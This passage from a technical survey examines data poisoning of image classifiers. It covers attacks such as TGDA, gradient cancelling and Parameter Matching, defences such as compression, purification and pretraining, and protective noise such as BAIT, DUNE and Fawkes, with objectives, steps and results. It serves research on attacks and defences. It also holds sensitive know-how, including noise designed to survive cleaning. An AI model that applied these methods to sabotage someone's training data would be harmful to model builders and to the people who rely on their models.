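The attacker finds v with the conjugate gradient method, which solves the equation without inverting or storing H. It starts with a guess for v, multiplies it by H, compares the product with ∇G, and corrects v along a direction chosen to avoid undoing earlier corrections. Each round needs one Hessian-vector product, and a modest number of rounds gives an approximate answer. The method is designed for a loss that curves upwards in every direction, and a deep network's loss may not.

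Lu and colleagues also avoid optimising the poisoned images one by one. Their ξ is the set of parameters of a second network, which takes clean images with their labels and outputs poisoned versions. The attack has these steps:

1. Train the generating network to reproduce its input, and train a surrogate classifier on the clean data.
2. Use the generating network to turn a sample of clean images into poisoned ones, keeping their labels.
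3. Update the generating network once, using the total derivative.
4. Train the surrogate for 20 steps on the clean and poisoned images together.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then train a new classifier from scratch on the clean data and the final poison.

The computation needed for each TGDA update does not depend on how many images the attacker wants to add. On MNIST, with added images equal to 3% of the clean set, TGDA took 75 hours against a convolutional network and lowered its accuracy by 1.11 points. The back-gradient attack, which makes its images one at a time, took 2,153 hours and lowered accuracy by 0.09 points.

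The surrogate's 20 steps matter because they let it adapt to the poison. Against a three-layer network on MNIST, the attack lowered accuracy by 1.50 points with 20 surrogate steps per round, 1.01 with one and 0.02 with none. Taking 20 attacker steps for every surrogate step increased the drop to 1.71 points but needed about ten times the computation of the standard version. Resetting the surrogate to its clean weights in each round weakened the attack.

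On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.95% to 89.41%, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points over three runs. Since the attacker removes no clean images, the whole loss of 5.54 points is harm by the saboteur's standard. The attack took 162 hours, with the dataset split into eight parts and each part attacked separately on its own graphics card. An adapted version of MetaPoison reduced accuracy to 92.90% in 108 hours. Error-minimising noise left accuracy at 94.76%, about the same as adding images with wrong labels (94.79%).

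Lu and colleagues tested on MNIST whether the attack needs a separate validation loss. The zero-sum form, which lacks one, lowered logistic regression's accuracy by only 0.02 points, compared with 2.79 for the original attack, and made both the three-layer and convolutional networks slightly more accurate. An earlier zero-sum attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, rerun for the same comparison, lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 2.55 points. That attacker can choose the labels as well as the images, so the zero-sum form may fail partly because the labels must stay correct.

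### Whether the poisoned images are clean-label

TGDA never changes a label, so it is clean-label in the looser sense. The stricter sense requires the poison to look right to a person. TGDA has no perturbation budget, so only the initial training to reproduce images keeps the poison looking that way.

In the MNIST tests, staying close to real images did not weaken the attack. Without the initial training, the poisoned digits looked visibly different from real ones and lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.41 points instead of 1.11. This shows that a good starting point helps the optimisation, but not how much damage the attack would do if every pixel had to stay within 8/255 of its original value.

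### Aiming for a chosen set of bad weights

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) compared TGDA with an attacker who can overwrite a network's weights directly. On MNIST, TGDA's poison changed a convolutional network's weights by 74% of their original size but lowered accuracy by only 1.11 percentage points. Directly changing the weights by 50%, in a way chosen to raise the loss, lowered accuracy by 24.78 points. Much more harmful weights therefore exist at a similar distance from the original ones, and poison may be able to steer training towards them.

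Their attack, gradient cancelling, starts with such weights as a target. For a target θ, let g_C be the average gradient of the loss on the clean images and g_P the average on the poisoned ones. If the attacker adds r poisoned images per clean image, training can settle at θ only if the two gradients cancel, so the attacker minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\big\|g_C(\theta)+r\,g_P(\theta)\big\|^2.$$

The target model stays fixed, so the attacker can compute g_C once and adjust only the pixels of the poisoned images, without simulating any training. The attack generalises the KKT attack to any differentiable loss and uses better targets than models trained on flipped labels. Gradient alignment matches only the direction of two gradients, but this attack must also match their sizes so that they cancel.

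The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The clean network scores 94.95%.

| Attack | r = 3% (ρ = 2.9%) | r = 10% (ρ = 9.1%) | r = 100% (ρ = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGDA | 5.54 | 6.28 | 17.21 |
| Gradient alignment | 6.01 | 7.62 | 9.80 |
| Gradient cancelling | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |

Gradient cancelling does most of its damage with the first 3% of poisoned data. On TinyImageNet, a larger dataset of downsized ImageNet pictures, a ResNet-34 lost 13.22 points of accuracy at 3% and 20.15 at 100%. On MNIST, it made almost no difference at r = 3% whether the poisoned images replaced random clean images or were added to them.

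Some of the MNIST results depend on poison images with pixel values outside the valid range, which the basic attack allows. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to that range, the accuracy loss at r = 3% fell from 9.55 to 5.87 points for the convolutional network and from 22.79 to 11.28 for logistic regression. The clipped attack still does far more damage than TGDA, but clipping doesn't ensure that a poisoned image resembles the original.

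The size of the effect on CIFAR-10 is also uncertain. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* reports a comparison in which the best earlier attack lowered accuracy by only one point. Differences in the trainer's procedure may explain part of the gap.

### Which weights poison can reach

For some models, Lu and colleagues can calculate how much poison a target requires. Take logistic regression with two classes labelled +1 and −1, and write each example as z = yx, its input multiplied by its label. Its gradient is −z/(1 + e^(w·z)). The component of this gradient along the target weights w depends only on t = w·z:

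$$w\cdot g(z)=-\frac{t}{1+e^{t}}\ \ge\ -0.278.$$

The minimum occurs at t ≈ 1.278. A poisoned point that the target model fits with great confidence has almost no gradient, and one that it misclassifies pulls in the wrong direction, so no point can contribute less than −0.278. If the clean data contribute a positive amount w·g_C, the attacker needs at least

$$r\ \ge\ \tau=\frac{w\cdot g_C}{0.278}$$

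to cancel it. With no restrictions on the poisoned points, Lu and colleagues prove that this much is also enough. They tested the threshold on a two-dimensional problem with 200 points. Gradient cancelling lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 100% to 0% when r was at least τ, and failed to reach the target below it. Squared error has no such threshold, because its gradient can grow without limit in either direction. A very small amount of poison can then produce any target, provided the points can lie far enough from the real data.

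The attacker needs far less poison if the target model is wrong with little confidence, as a case with one weight shows. Suppose every clean example has z = 1 and the attacker wants a negative weight, so that the model misclassifies all of them. For a target of w = −2, the clean contribution is 1.76 and the threshold τ is 6.3, or more than six poisoned points for every clean one. The threshold falls to 1.1 for w = −0.5 and to 0.19 for w = −0.1, although all three targets have zero accuracy.

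Lu and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST. Halving the target weights for logistic regression left its predictions unchanged but lowered τ from 1.15 to 0.54, and the accuracy loss at r = 3% rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points.

The example also shows the effect of a perturbation budget. To reach w = −0.1 with the least poison, the attacker has to place points at z = −12.8, far from the clean data and on the wrong side for their label. If the poisoned points had to stay between z = 0.5 and z = 1.5, their gradients would all have the same sign as the clean ones and could never cancel them, so no amount of such poison could produce a negative weight. Like the earlier one-weight example, this one does not apply directly to deep networks.

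For neural networks, reaching the threshold is necessary but not sufficient, because training from a random start may settle somewhere else even if the gradients cancel at the target. Lu and colleagues report τ = 1.29 for their ResNet-18 target, which would mean more poisoned images than clean ones. But they use the two-class formula because it predicts their results better. The limit they prove for ten classes is about four times smaller, roughly 0.33.

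The threshold does not limit the damage either. At r = 3%, far below either figure, the attack caused a drop of 13.73 points, compared with the 21.69 points that the target weights themselves would cause. An attacker who misses the target can still move the network a long way towards it, and a different target might be as harmful and easier to reach.

### The Parameter Matching Attack

Gradient cancelling and TGDA both assume that the attacker has the trainer's clean data and knows the architecture, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. Yu and Sakuma's Parameter Matching Attack (revised March 2025) relaxes both assumptions. They designed it for partial availability, where the trainer adds clean images that the data owner has never seen.

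Yu and Sakuma hypothesise that the usual objective fails in this setting because the attacker tries to raise the loss on clean images while the trainer lowers it. This explanation is plausible for a model that learns general features, but a network can also memorise its clean training images and do badly on new ones.

Their alternative is to choose a badly performing model, called the destination model, and steer training towards it. The owner simulates the trainer's clean data with the proxy images described earlier. The destination model trains on the proxy images with correct labels and on the owner's unperturbed images with random wrong labels. The owner then looks for perturbations that solve

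$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ d\big(\theta^*(\delta),\,\theta_{\text{des}}\big),$$

where θ*(δ) are the weights of a network trained on the proxy and the perturbed images, all with correct labels, and d measures the distance between two sets of weights. The wrong labels exist only inside the owner's simulation.

Solving this exactly would require a full training run for every change to the perturbations. Yu and Sakuma instead train the two networks side by side, borrowing a technique from dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one. At each step t, both networks take one training step, and the owner adjusts the perturbations in the current batch to reduce

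$$\frac{\|\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}-\theta_{t+1}\|^2}{\|\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}-\theta^{\text{des}}_{t}\|^2}.$$

The denominator is the squared length of the destination model's latest step. Dividing by it keeps the objective useful late in training, when the steps become small. As in Deep Confuse, the gradient passes through only one training step at a time.

The reachability results suggest why this might work. The destination model fits the proxy images, so if it also fits the trainer's clean images fairly well, the gradient of the clean images at the model's weights is small and the poison has little to cancel. But random wrong labels do not guarantee a bad model. In the tests with proxy data, the proxy is as large as the owner's perturbed set, so half of the destination model's training images have the correct label, and each of the nine wrong labels accounts for less than 6% of a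 class. A network that learned only the most common label for each class would still classify well, so the destination model performs badly only to the extent that it memorises the wrong labels.

### How much survives dilution

The table gives a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 in Yu and Sakuma's tests, averaged over ten runs. The network scores about 94% on clean data. All the attacks except CUDA may change pixel values by up to 25/255. CUDA uses its original blur settings. The first row repeats Huang and colleagues' results for the clean images alone, which Yu and Sakuma's comparison does not include.

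| Training images | ρ = 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean part alone (Huang and colleagues) | 92.56 | 89.77 | 84.30 | – |
| Error-minimising | 91.9 | 90.1 | 90.9 | 19.2 |
| Robust Error-Minimising | 93.5 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 21.8 |
| Deep Confuse | 92.9 | 91.3 | 86.4 | 14.8 |
| Targeted adversarial examples | 91.9 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 8.2 |
| Linearly separable noise | 92.8 | 91.4 | 88.1 | 19.1 |
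| Autoregressive noise | 93.2 | 91.8 | 88.4 | 11.8 |
| CUDA | 92.7 | 91.6 | 88.6 | 18.5 |
| Parameter Matching, trainer's clean images known | 71.5 | 63.8 | 57.8 | 14.8 |
| Parameter Matching, proxy images | 72.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 19.4 |

All seven earlier attacks work well when the whole training set is perturbed, but when only 80% is perturbed, accuracy stays above what 10,000 clean images alone gave. The two sets of experiments use different training settings, so small differences mean little. Still, the 93.8% accuracy with Robust Error-Minimising noise is close to that from a fully clean training set, which suggests that the network learned a good deal from the perturbed images once it also had clean ones.

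When the owner knows the trainer's clean images, the Parameter Matching Attack lowers accuracy by 21 to 27 points compared with training on the clean part alone. Using a proxy weakens the attack by only 2.4 points at a ratio of 80%, and by less at lower ratios. Some of the apparent damage in the proxy tests may come from a smaller training set, because Yu and Sakuma must reserve part of CIFAR-10 as the proxy. If they divide up the whole training set, the trainer has only about 5,600 clean images at a ratio of 80%. But a ResNet-18 reached 81.01% on 5,000 clean images in the experiments on autoregressive noise, so a score of 60.2% still suggests substantial harm.

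The attack also transfers to other networks. Perturbations made on a three-layer convolutional network lowered DenseNet-121's accuracy from 95.2% to 55.5% and VGG-16's from 90.8% to 54.8% at a ratio of 80%. The attack was weaker against both when the surrogate was a ResNet-18. Yu and Sakuma speculate that the distance between two networks is easier to reduce when they have fewer parameters. Adversarial training raised the ResNet-18's accuracy only from 60.2% to 63.4%.

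These results depend heavily on the perturbation budget. At 8/255, the usual limit, accuracy was 90.9%, 91.3% and 92.3% for ratios of 80%, 60% and 40%, so the attack had very little effect. At 16/255 it was 78.0%, 83.9% and 91.1%. Yu and Sakuma define availability attacks by their imperceptible perturbations, but changes of 25/255, nearly a tenth of a pixel's full range, are much harder to hide from a careful viewer. The label can still be correct, since a perturbed image of a dog may still look like a dog.

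The attacker also needs to poison a large share of the training set. When 20% of it was poisoned, even perturbations of 25/255 left accuracy at 88.4%. Yu and Sakuma consider 40% a reasonable minimum, because a trainer who wanted a lower share would need more than 1.5 clean images for every poisoned image the owner has released. Poisoning may therefore protect a large dataset published by one organisation, but it offers little protection to a person whose photographs are a tiny fraction of a scraped collection, unless those photographs make up a class of their own.

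The owner's assumption about the trainer's other data is easier to meet in these experiments than in practice. Yu and Sakuma draw the perturbed images, the proxy and the trainer's clean images from the same dataset, so the proxy matches the clean images. A company that combines photographs from several websites may have clean images that differ from the owner's in subject, quality or labelling.

A trainer who keeps its sources separate can also find the poison. Yu and Sakuma train a separate model on each source and measure its accuracy on clean test images. A model trained only on perturbed images has very low accuracy, so the test identified the poisoned source every time. Discarding that source ends the sabotage, but a data owner who wanted to keep its images out of training still succeeds. The test requires trustworthy test data, extra training runs and sources large enough to train a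 model on. It would be much harder to apply to images from thousands of users who each contributed only a few.

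## When the trainer cleans the images, starts from pretrained weights or trains later

In most attacks, the attacker assumes that the trainer uses the images exactly as released, starts from random weights and trains with today's methods. A trainer can break any of these assumptions without knowing which images are poisoned.

### Compression and greyscale conversion

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) disputes the view, which it attributes to earlier research, that no practical and effective countermeasure exists. Its method discards some image information before training by converting the images to greyscale, compressing them as JPEG files or storing fewer bits per pixel value. All 12 attacks it tested were vulnerable to this method. On CIFAR-10, the method restored accuracy to 81.73% on average, slightly better than adversarial training and with less computation.

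Greyscale conversion removes noise that consists of colour shifts. A grey value is a weighted sum of a pixel's red, green and blue values, usually with weights of 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11. If the attacker adds 8 to the red value and subtracts 4 from the green one, the sum rises by 2.40 and falls by 2.36, so the grey value stays almost the same. Noise that raises all three values by 8 also raises the grey value by 8.

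JPEG compression mainly removes fine-grained noise. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block by 64 numbers, one for the average and 63 for patterns of increasing fineness. It then rounds each number to a multiple of a step size. Noise of 8/255 spread evenly over the 64 numbers changes each by about 8. At quality 10, a very low setting, the smallest step for brightness is normally 50, so any number between −25 and 25 becomes zero. Most blocks of a photograph contain little fine detail, so their numbers for the finest patterns round to zero with or without the noise.

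According to *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, the best conversion depends on how much the attacker's surrogate was trained. Barely trained surrogates, like the one used to make error-minimising noise, tend to produce smooth, coloured patterns that greyscale conversion removes. Fully trained surrogates, like those used to make adversarial examples, produce finer patterns that JPEG compression removes. The trainer needs some clean labelled images to find out which conversion works, but does not need the attack's code or any clean images for training.

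An attacker who expects a particular conversion can design noise that survives it, as PIL's noise survives greyscale conversion. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* tested attacks adapted to compression and judged that they fell far short of fully overcoming it.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove random noise from pictures. To purify a poisoned image x, the trainer first adds Gaussian noise z:

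$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{a}\,x+\sqrt{1-a}\,z,\qquad 0<a<1.$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the trainer trains on the result. A smaller *a* removes more of the poison but also more of the picture, so the model has to generate more detail and may change the object.

The added noise is much larger than the poison at any one pixel. With a = 0.9 and pixel values between −1 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, while a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to 0.06. But the noise doesn't erase the pattern. A detector given the pattern in advance could combine all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and the pattern would stand out by about ten standard deviations.

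Purification therefore depends on the diffusion model not having learned the poison's pattern. A model trained on clean photographs fills in what photographs usually contain, which does not include the poison. If the trainer fitted the diffusion model to the poisoned images, the model would probably learn to restore the poison. So the trainer needs clean images of a similar kind, or a diffusion model that someone else trained on such images.

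### Learned augmentation

Ordinary augmentation leaves many attacks intact because crops and flips do not destroy the pattern. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, search for transformations that do. Their trainer fits a surrogate f to the poisoned images until it relies on the shortcut, then freezes it. Any transformation T that sharply raises the surrogate's loss has probably damaged the shortcut, so the trainer maximises

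$$\mathcal{L}(f(T(x)),y)-\lambda_1\|\phi(T(x))-\phi(x)\|^2-\lambda_2\|T(x)-x\|^2.$$

Here φ(x) denotes the features a pretrained network extracts from the image. Without the two penalties, the trainer could raise the loss by destroying the image.

The search covers up to 18 operations, including shearing, blurring and colour changes. At each stage the trainer blends the results of all the operations with adjustable weights, so that it can use gradients to find which ones to favour. UEraser, an earlier method, instead tries random combinations of three operations and keeps the version of each image with the highest loss.

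Simply training on the transformed images left accuracy near 25%, because some of the learned combinations did not remove enough of the pattern. Dang and colleagues therefore adopted UEraser's schedule, in which the trainer makes several versions of each image in the early epochs and trains on the one with the highest loss. A ResNet-18 then reached 80.0% on CIFAR-10 poisoned with error-minimising noise and 85.88% with NTGA. Sampling the same operations at random gave 77.29% and 80.28%, so most of the recovery comes from the operations and from training on the highest-loss version.

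The learned policy does not transfer well between attacks. Random sampling did better against autoregressive noise and Deep Confuse than a policy learned on another kind of poison. A trainer always has the poisoned images and can fit a new surrogate to them, which makes poor transfer less of a problem. Poor transfer would matter more for a scraped collection in which different owners had used different tools.

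### Noise designed to survive cleaning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, present DUNE, an attack designed to withstand both compression and purification. It combines two changes to the images. The first is a small perturbation that moves each image towards the class a fixed number of places further down the list. This is the targeted adversarial objective again, but with gradients from several pretrained networks. The second is a uniform shift in the red, green and blue values, the same for every image of a class.

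A uniform shift changes only the average of each JPEG block, which compression preserves better than fine detail. It is also unlike the Gaussian noise that a diffusion model removes. Since the shift is three numbers per class, the attacker can find it without gradients, by trying many candidates and moving them towards the best ones found so far.

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report that average accuracy under seven defences is lower with DUNE than with any of 12 earlier attacks, apparently by 15 to 51 points. The comparison favours DUNE because its colour shift is added to the usual pixel budget and only measures of visual similarity limit it. A trainer could remove a uniform shift by subtracting each image's average colour, though this would leave the first perturbation in place. DUNE did remain effective against two defences designed with knowledge of both parts of the attack.

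### Starting from pretrained weights

People who train a classifier on a modest image collection usually fine-tune a network already trained on a large dataset rather than start from random weights. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six earlier kinds of unlearnable examples against a trainer who started from ImageNet weights and fine-tuned every layer.

The table gives clean test accuracy (%) for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. TUE (Transferable Unlearnable Examples) and GUE (Game Unlearnable Example) are surrogate-based methods, and BAIT is the remedy Li and colleagues propose. All the noise is within the paper's usual comparison settings. The last two columns add JPEG compression to pretraining.

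| Training images | From scratch | Pretrained | Pretrained, JPEG quality 90 | Pretrained, JPEG quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 84.10 | 82.64 | 73.95 |
| Error-minimising | 16.42 | 61.82 | 68.22 | 74.46 |
| Robust Error-Minimising | 15.18 | 74.46 | 77.15 | 75.33 |
| Linearly separable noise | 13.54 | 54.20 | 55.47 | 71.00 |
| TUE | 10.67 | 82.72 | 81.21 | 75.11 |
| GUE | 13.25 | 23.17 | 60.94 | 72.88 |
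| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 | 15.91 | 68.08 |

Pretraining alone almost completely defeats TUE and weakens all the other earlier attacks. GUE remains the most effective, but adding light compression to pretraining raises the accuracy of models trained on GUE-poisoned data from 23.17% to 60.94%. Training on clean data gave 84.10%, about ten points below what a ResNet-18 usually reaches from scratch, so the fine-tuning procedure was not strong and a more careful trainer might recover more accuracy. The noise harmed transformer-based networks less, and some trained on TUE-poisoned data still exceeded 90%.

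The likely reason is that a pretrained network already has useful features of objects, so from the first step it can lower its loss by connecting them to the labels. When training starts from random weights, the noise is the easiest thing to learn. To test this explanation, Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, and accuracy fell as they replaced more. Freezing one of the first two pretrained layers raised accuracy for several attacks, probably because the network could no longer adapt its early filters to the noise.

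Giving the attacker a pretrained surrogate is not enough to restore the protection. It made Robust Error-Minimising noise more effective, lowering test accuracy from 74.46% to 56.08%, but accuracy barely changed for error-minimising noise (59.84%) and TUE (82.65%).

BAIT changes the objective instead. Let xⁱ be an image of class i, δⁱ the noise pattern for that class and yⁱ its label. For pairs of different classes i and j, the attacker solves

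$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x^i+\delta^j;\theta^*),y^j)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x^i+\delta^i;\theta),y^i).$$

In the inner problem, the network trains on images that carry their own class's pattern and their correct label, as the real trainer's network will. In the outer problem, the attacker puts the dog pattern on a picture of a cat and adjusts the pattern until the network classifies the picture as a dog. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* used the same swap to measure how closely a trained network's predictions follow the noise, whereas BAIT optimises the noise to make the predictions follow it. The mismatched images and patterns occur only in the attacker's simulation, so the released images keep their correct labels.

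The attacker unrolls one training step at a time and chooses the wrong class j in three stages, from easy to hard. It is first the wrong class to which the network assigns the highest probability, then a random wrong class, then the least likely one. Accuracy was 23.68% with only the first stage, 20.60% with the first two and 14.40% with all three. The objective seems to matter more than the surrogate's starting point. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 20.77% with a pretrained surrogate and 22.83% with a randomly initialised one.

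BAIT still depends on conditions the trainer controls. Compressing the images to JPEG quality 10 restored accuracy to 68.08%, six points below the clean result at that quality. Li and colleagues discount this setting because it leaves obvious visual artefacts, but those don't matter to a trainer who wants accuracy. Clean data also undoes most of the effect. With 90% of the images perturbed, accuracy was 71.88%, above the 67.57% from training on the clean 10% alone. Orthogonal projection would be an obvious next test, because BAIT uses one pattern per class and projection removed class-wise error-minimising noise almost completely.

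### Training later

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that such improvements cannot help with pictures already released. An owner cannot change a picture once someone has scraped it, and the trainer can store it and choose a training method later. Because a person's face changes slowly, a picture that is useless to the trainer today may still identify the person in ten years. The protection therefore fails if any method that appears in that time works on the old pictures.

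Better tools for future uploads do not remove the trainer's advantage, because once the trainer has a method that works on pictures from before a certain date, it can ignore everything published later. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore deny that there is an arms race, and they look to legislation for protection.

The experiments tested two tools that people could use on their own photographs: Fawkes, with more than 500,000 downloads, and LowKey. Both add adversarial perturbations made using known face-recognition networks. The photographs came from FaceScrub, which has over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, one person perturbed all their published pictures, and the results are averaged over 20 people. The trainer used a pretrained network to extract features from every picture, then identified a new picture by finding the stored picture with the closest features.

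The tools worked against a standard network, whose error rate was between 55% and 77% for protected people, compared with 8% for unprotected ones. However, two kinds of trainer defeated the tools.

An adaptive trainer ran the public tools on pictures of half the people in the dataset and fine-tuned the network to produce matching features for the clean and perturbed versions. People who had protected their pictures with the tools were then no harder to recognise than anyone else. The trainer needs access to a tool but not to its code, and the task is easier than adversarial training because the perturbation is already fixed. The trainer could also detect perturbed pictures of people the detector had not seen, with 99.8% precision and recall. A tool that used secret randomness for each user might prevent such adaptation, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider how to design one an open problem.

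The other trainer knew nothing about the tools and used a different network. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, failed against every network except its surrogate, the network it was made on. The updated version, from April 2021, caused 100% error on its surrogate and worked on several established networks, but failed against MagFace and a fine-tuned version of CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. LowKey worked on MagFace but failed on CLIP.

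The dates weaken this evidence that waiting helps the trainer. The original Fawkes also failed against networks that already existed, so its failure against MagFace had little to do with time. MagFace appeared a month before the updated Fawkes, and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey. The face experiments therefore show that the perturbations do not transfer to some other networks, whether or not those networks are newer. A separate ImageNet experiment tests the effect of time more directly. Adversarial examples made on four networks available in 2015 fooled other networks of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones. However, these examples were used to attack trained models at test time, not to poison training data.

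The experiment on switching tools supports the argument better. The network that the new version of Fawkes had fooled completely had an error rate of only 6% when half of a person's pictures carried the old version's noise and half carried the new version's. With nearest-picture matching, a few usable pictures are enough to recognize someone, and even one unprotected picture greatly weakened the protection. Most people already have unprotected pictures online.

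The strength of the conclusion depends on how long the data stay valuable. A face can identify someone for decades, so two years of protection is not enough. For pictures of this season's products or current events, a two-year delay could be most of what the owner wanted. The argument also applies only to owners, since saboteurs may achieve their aim with the first model the trainer deploys.

Some later designers of protective noise, including Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, acknowledge that an owner cannot change examples after releasing them and may be at a disadvantage for that reason. BAIT and DUNE are instead designed to withstand particular countermeasures, an approach that can protect only pictures nobody has scraped yet.

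### Who commits first

In the Stackelberg game of Lu and colleagues, the attacker leads and the trainer follows, but the trainer can choose only the weights. The trainer commits to a training procedure before the attacker moves, and the attacker optimises against that procedure.

Later training reverses this order. Let 𝒜 be the set of procedures available to the trainer, including cleaning, pretraining and methods not yet invented, and let L(A, δ) be the clean test loss when procedure A meets perturbations δ. Then

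$$\max_{\delta}\ \min_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\ L(A,\delta)\ \le\ \min_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\ \max_{\delta}\ L(A,\delta).$$

On the left-hand side, the owner publishes first and the trainer then picks the best procedure for those images. On the right-hand side, the trainer commits to a procedure first and the attacker tailors the poison to it. An experiment in which the attacker knows the procedure corresponds to the right-hand side, so it can overstate what an owner will achieve. Adding procedures to 𝒜 can lower the left-hand side but cannot raise it. The trainer needs clean test images to identify the best procedure, but not the owner's originals.

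An owner who wants lasting protection needs a lower bound on the left-hand side. Testing against a list of known procedures cannot provide one. Two recent methods offer a formal guarantee.

### A certificate for nearby weights

*Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Derui Wang and colleagues, 2025) certifies a neighbourhood of the weights θ̂ of one surrogate trained on the perturbed images. The owner makes many noisy copies of the surrogate by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to θ̂, and measures the clean test accuracy of each copy.

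The owner then picks a share q, such as 90%, and a radius η, and finds an accuracy t that a somewhat larger share of the copies do not exceed:

$$q'=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\eta/\sigma\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If η equals σ, a q of 90% requires a q′ of 98.9%. The guarantee is that, for any weights within distance η of θ̂, at least a share q of their noisy copies also have accuracy of at most t. Because the owner estimates t from samples, it holds with a chosen level of confidence.

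The certificate covers infinitely many models without retraining any of them, but it does not bound every model in the neighbourhood, since up to a share 1 − q of the noisy copies may do better than the bound. It also does not show that the trainer's weights will lie in the neighbourhood. A network trained from another random start usually ends up far away, and reordering the neurons in a layer can move the weights a long way without changing any predictions. A network with a different architecture cannot lie in the neighbourhood. Training on purified images or from pretrained weights can also produce weights outside it, so the certificate does not cover a trainer who waits for better methods.

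### Raising the error of the best possible classifier

The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier for a given distribution,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-\max_c\,p(c\mid x)\big],$$

where p(c | x) is the probability that an image x belongs to class c. No training method can do better on that distribution, so a high Bayes error would seem to settle the matter for every trainer, present or future.

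Zhang and colleagues estimate p(c | x) from the labels of the other training images, giving more weight to images more similar to x. For photographs, they measure similarity between the features that a ResNet-18 extracts. The attacker then changes the pixels by at most 8/255 to maximise the estimated error. On CIFAR-10, the estimated error rose from 5.65% to 24.53%.

Under their theorem, the estimated Bayes error of the perturbed images is at least as high as that of the original images if the attacker's steps are small enough. A corollary extends this to a mixture in which some images must stay clean. The guarantee is only that the estimated error does not fall, so an attack that changes nothing would satisfy it.

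Another problem is that the Bayes error limits accuracy on perturbed images, while the attacker wants low accuracy on clean ones. Suppose two classes are normally distributed with means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is at zero, with an error of 15.9%. If the attacker moves every example 0.5 towards the other class, the Bayes error rises to 30.9%. But the best boundary is still at zero, so a trainer who finds it classifies clean examples as well as before.

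The true Bayes error of clean-label images cannot rise far. If people can still name the object in 95% of the perturbed pictures, they classify them with 5% error, so the Bayes error is at most 5%. An estimate of 24.53% must then largely reflect the features used to measure similarity, and another network may separate the classes better. Zhang and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the true value as the data grow, but the number of examples their bound requires rises exponentially with the number of dimensions.

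The proof also has a gap, because it relies on a result for functions whose gradient changes smoothly but shows only that the gradient is bounded. The estimate has kinks wherever two classes tie for the most votes, and raising the error pushes images towards such ties.

The experiments are more persuasive than the guarantee. Besides the harm to mixed datasets described earlier, training on a fully perturbed CIFAR-10 left a ResNet-18 with 28.12% accuracy and four other networks with 18.14% to 30.54%.

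Adversarial training raised the ResNet-18's accuracy to 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the roughly 95% from ordinary training on clean images and call the adversarially trained model largely unusable. Adversarial training on clean images is a fairer baseline, and *Image Shortcut Squeezing* reports 84.99% for it. This suggests that the poison causes only about half of the 20-point loss, though the figures come from separate papers.

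A ten-point drop in accuracy is still real protection. Judging by the earlier experiments on autoregressive noise, this trainer would have done better with a tenth as many clean images. But "unusable" is too strong for a model that is right three times out of four, when guessing would be right once in ten. A trainer who only needed rough labels for sorting pictures could use it. The test also included only one countermeasure, adversarial training, and compression, purification and pretrained weights might each recover more accuracy.

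## When the attacker does not know the labels or the learning task

In nearly every attack so far, the attacker and the trainer use the same labels. The attacker needs the label $y_i$ to compute the loss $\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)$ that the inner problem minimises, and class-wise noise assigns one pattern to each label. But a photographer who publishes pictures does not know what labels a trainer will attach to them, or whether the trainer will use labels at all.

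### The same pictures under other labels

Suppose a training set has 400 photographs, 100 each of Siamese cats, Persian cats, beagles and poodles. Half the photographs of each breed show Ann's animals and half show Ben's. The attacker adds pattern A to every cat photograph and pattern B to every dog photograph. The table shows how many training images a network could classify correctly from the pattern alone.

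| Trainer's labels | Number of classes | Correct by guessing | Correct from the pattern alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Breed | 4 | 25% | 50% |
| Owner | 2 | 50% | 50% |

If the trainer labels the pictures by owner, the pattern is useless as a shortcut, and the network has to find cues in the pictures themselves, such as each owner's furniture. If the trainer labels them by breed, the network has to learn how a Siamese differs from a Persian. But it can still use the pattern to tell cats from dogs, so it may mistake a Siamese in a clean picture for a beagle, and some of the protection remains.

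Smaller groups would be safer for the attacker, because four patterns, one for each breed, would also predict the species perfectly. A separate pattern for every picture would determine any label, but the network would have to memorise the patterns one by one, and random sample-wise noise barely lowered accuracy in Fowl and colleagues' tests. The attacker therefore needs groups large enough for a network to learn their patterns easily, but small enough that the pictures in each group share a label under any labelling the trainer is likely to choose.

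### Unlearnable Clusters

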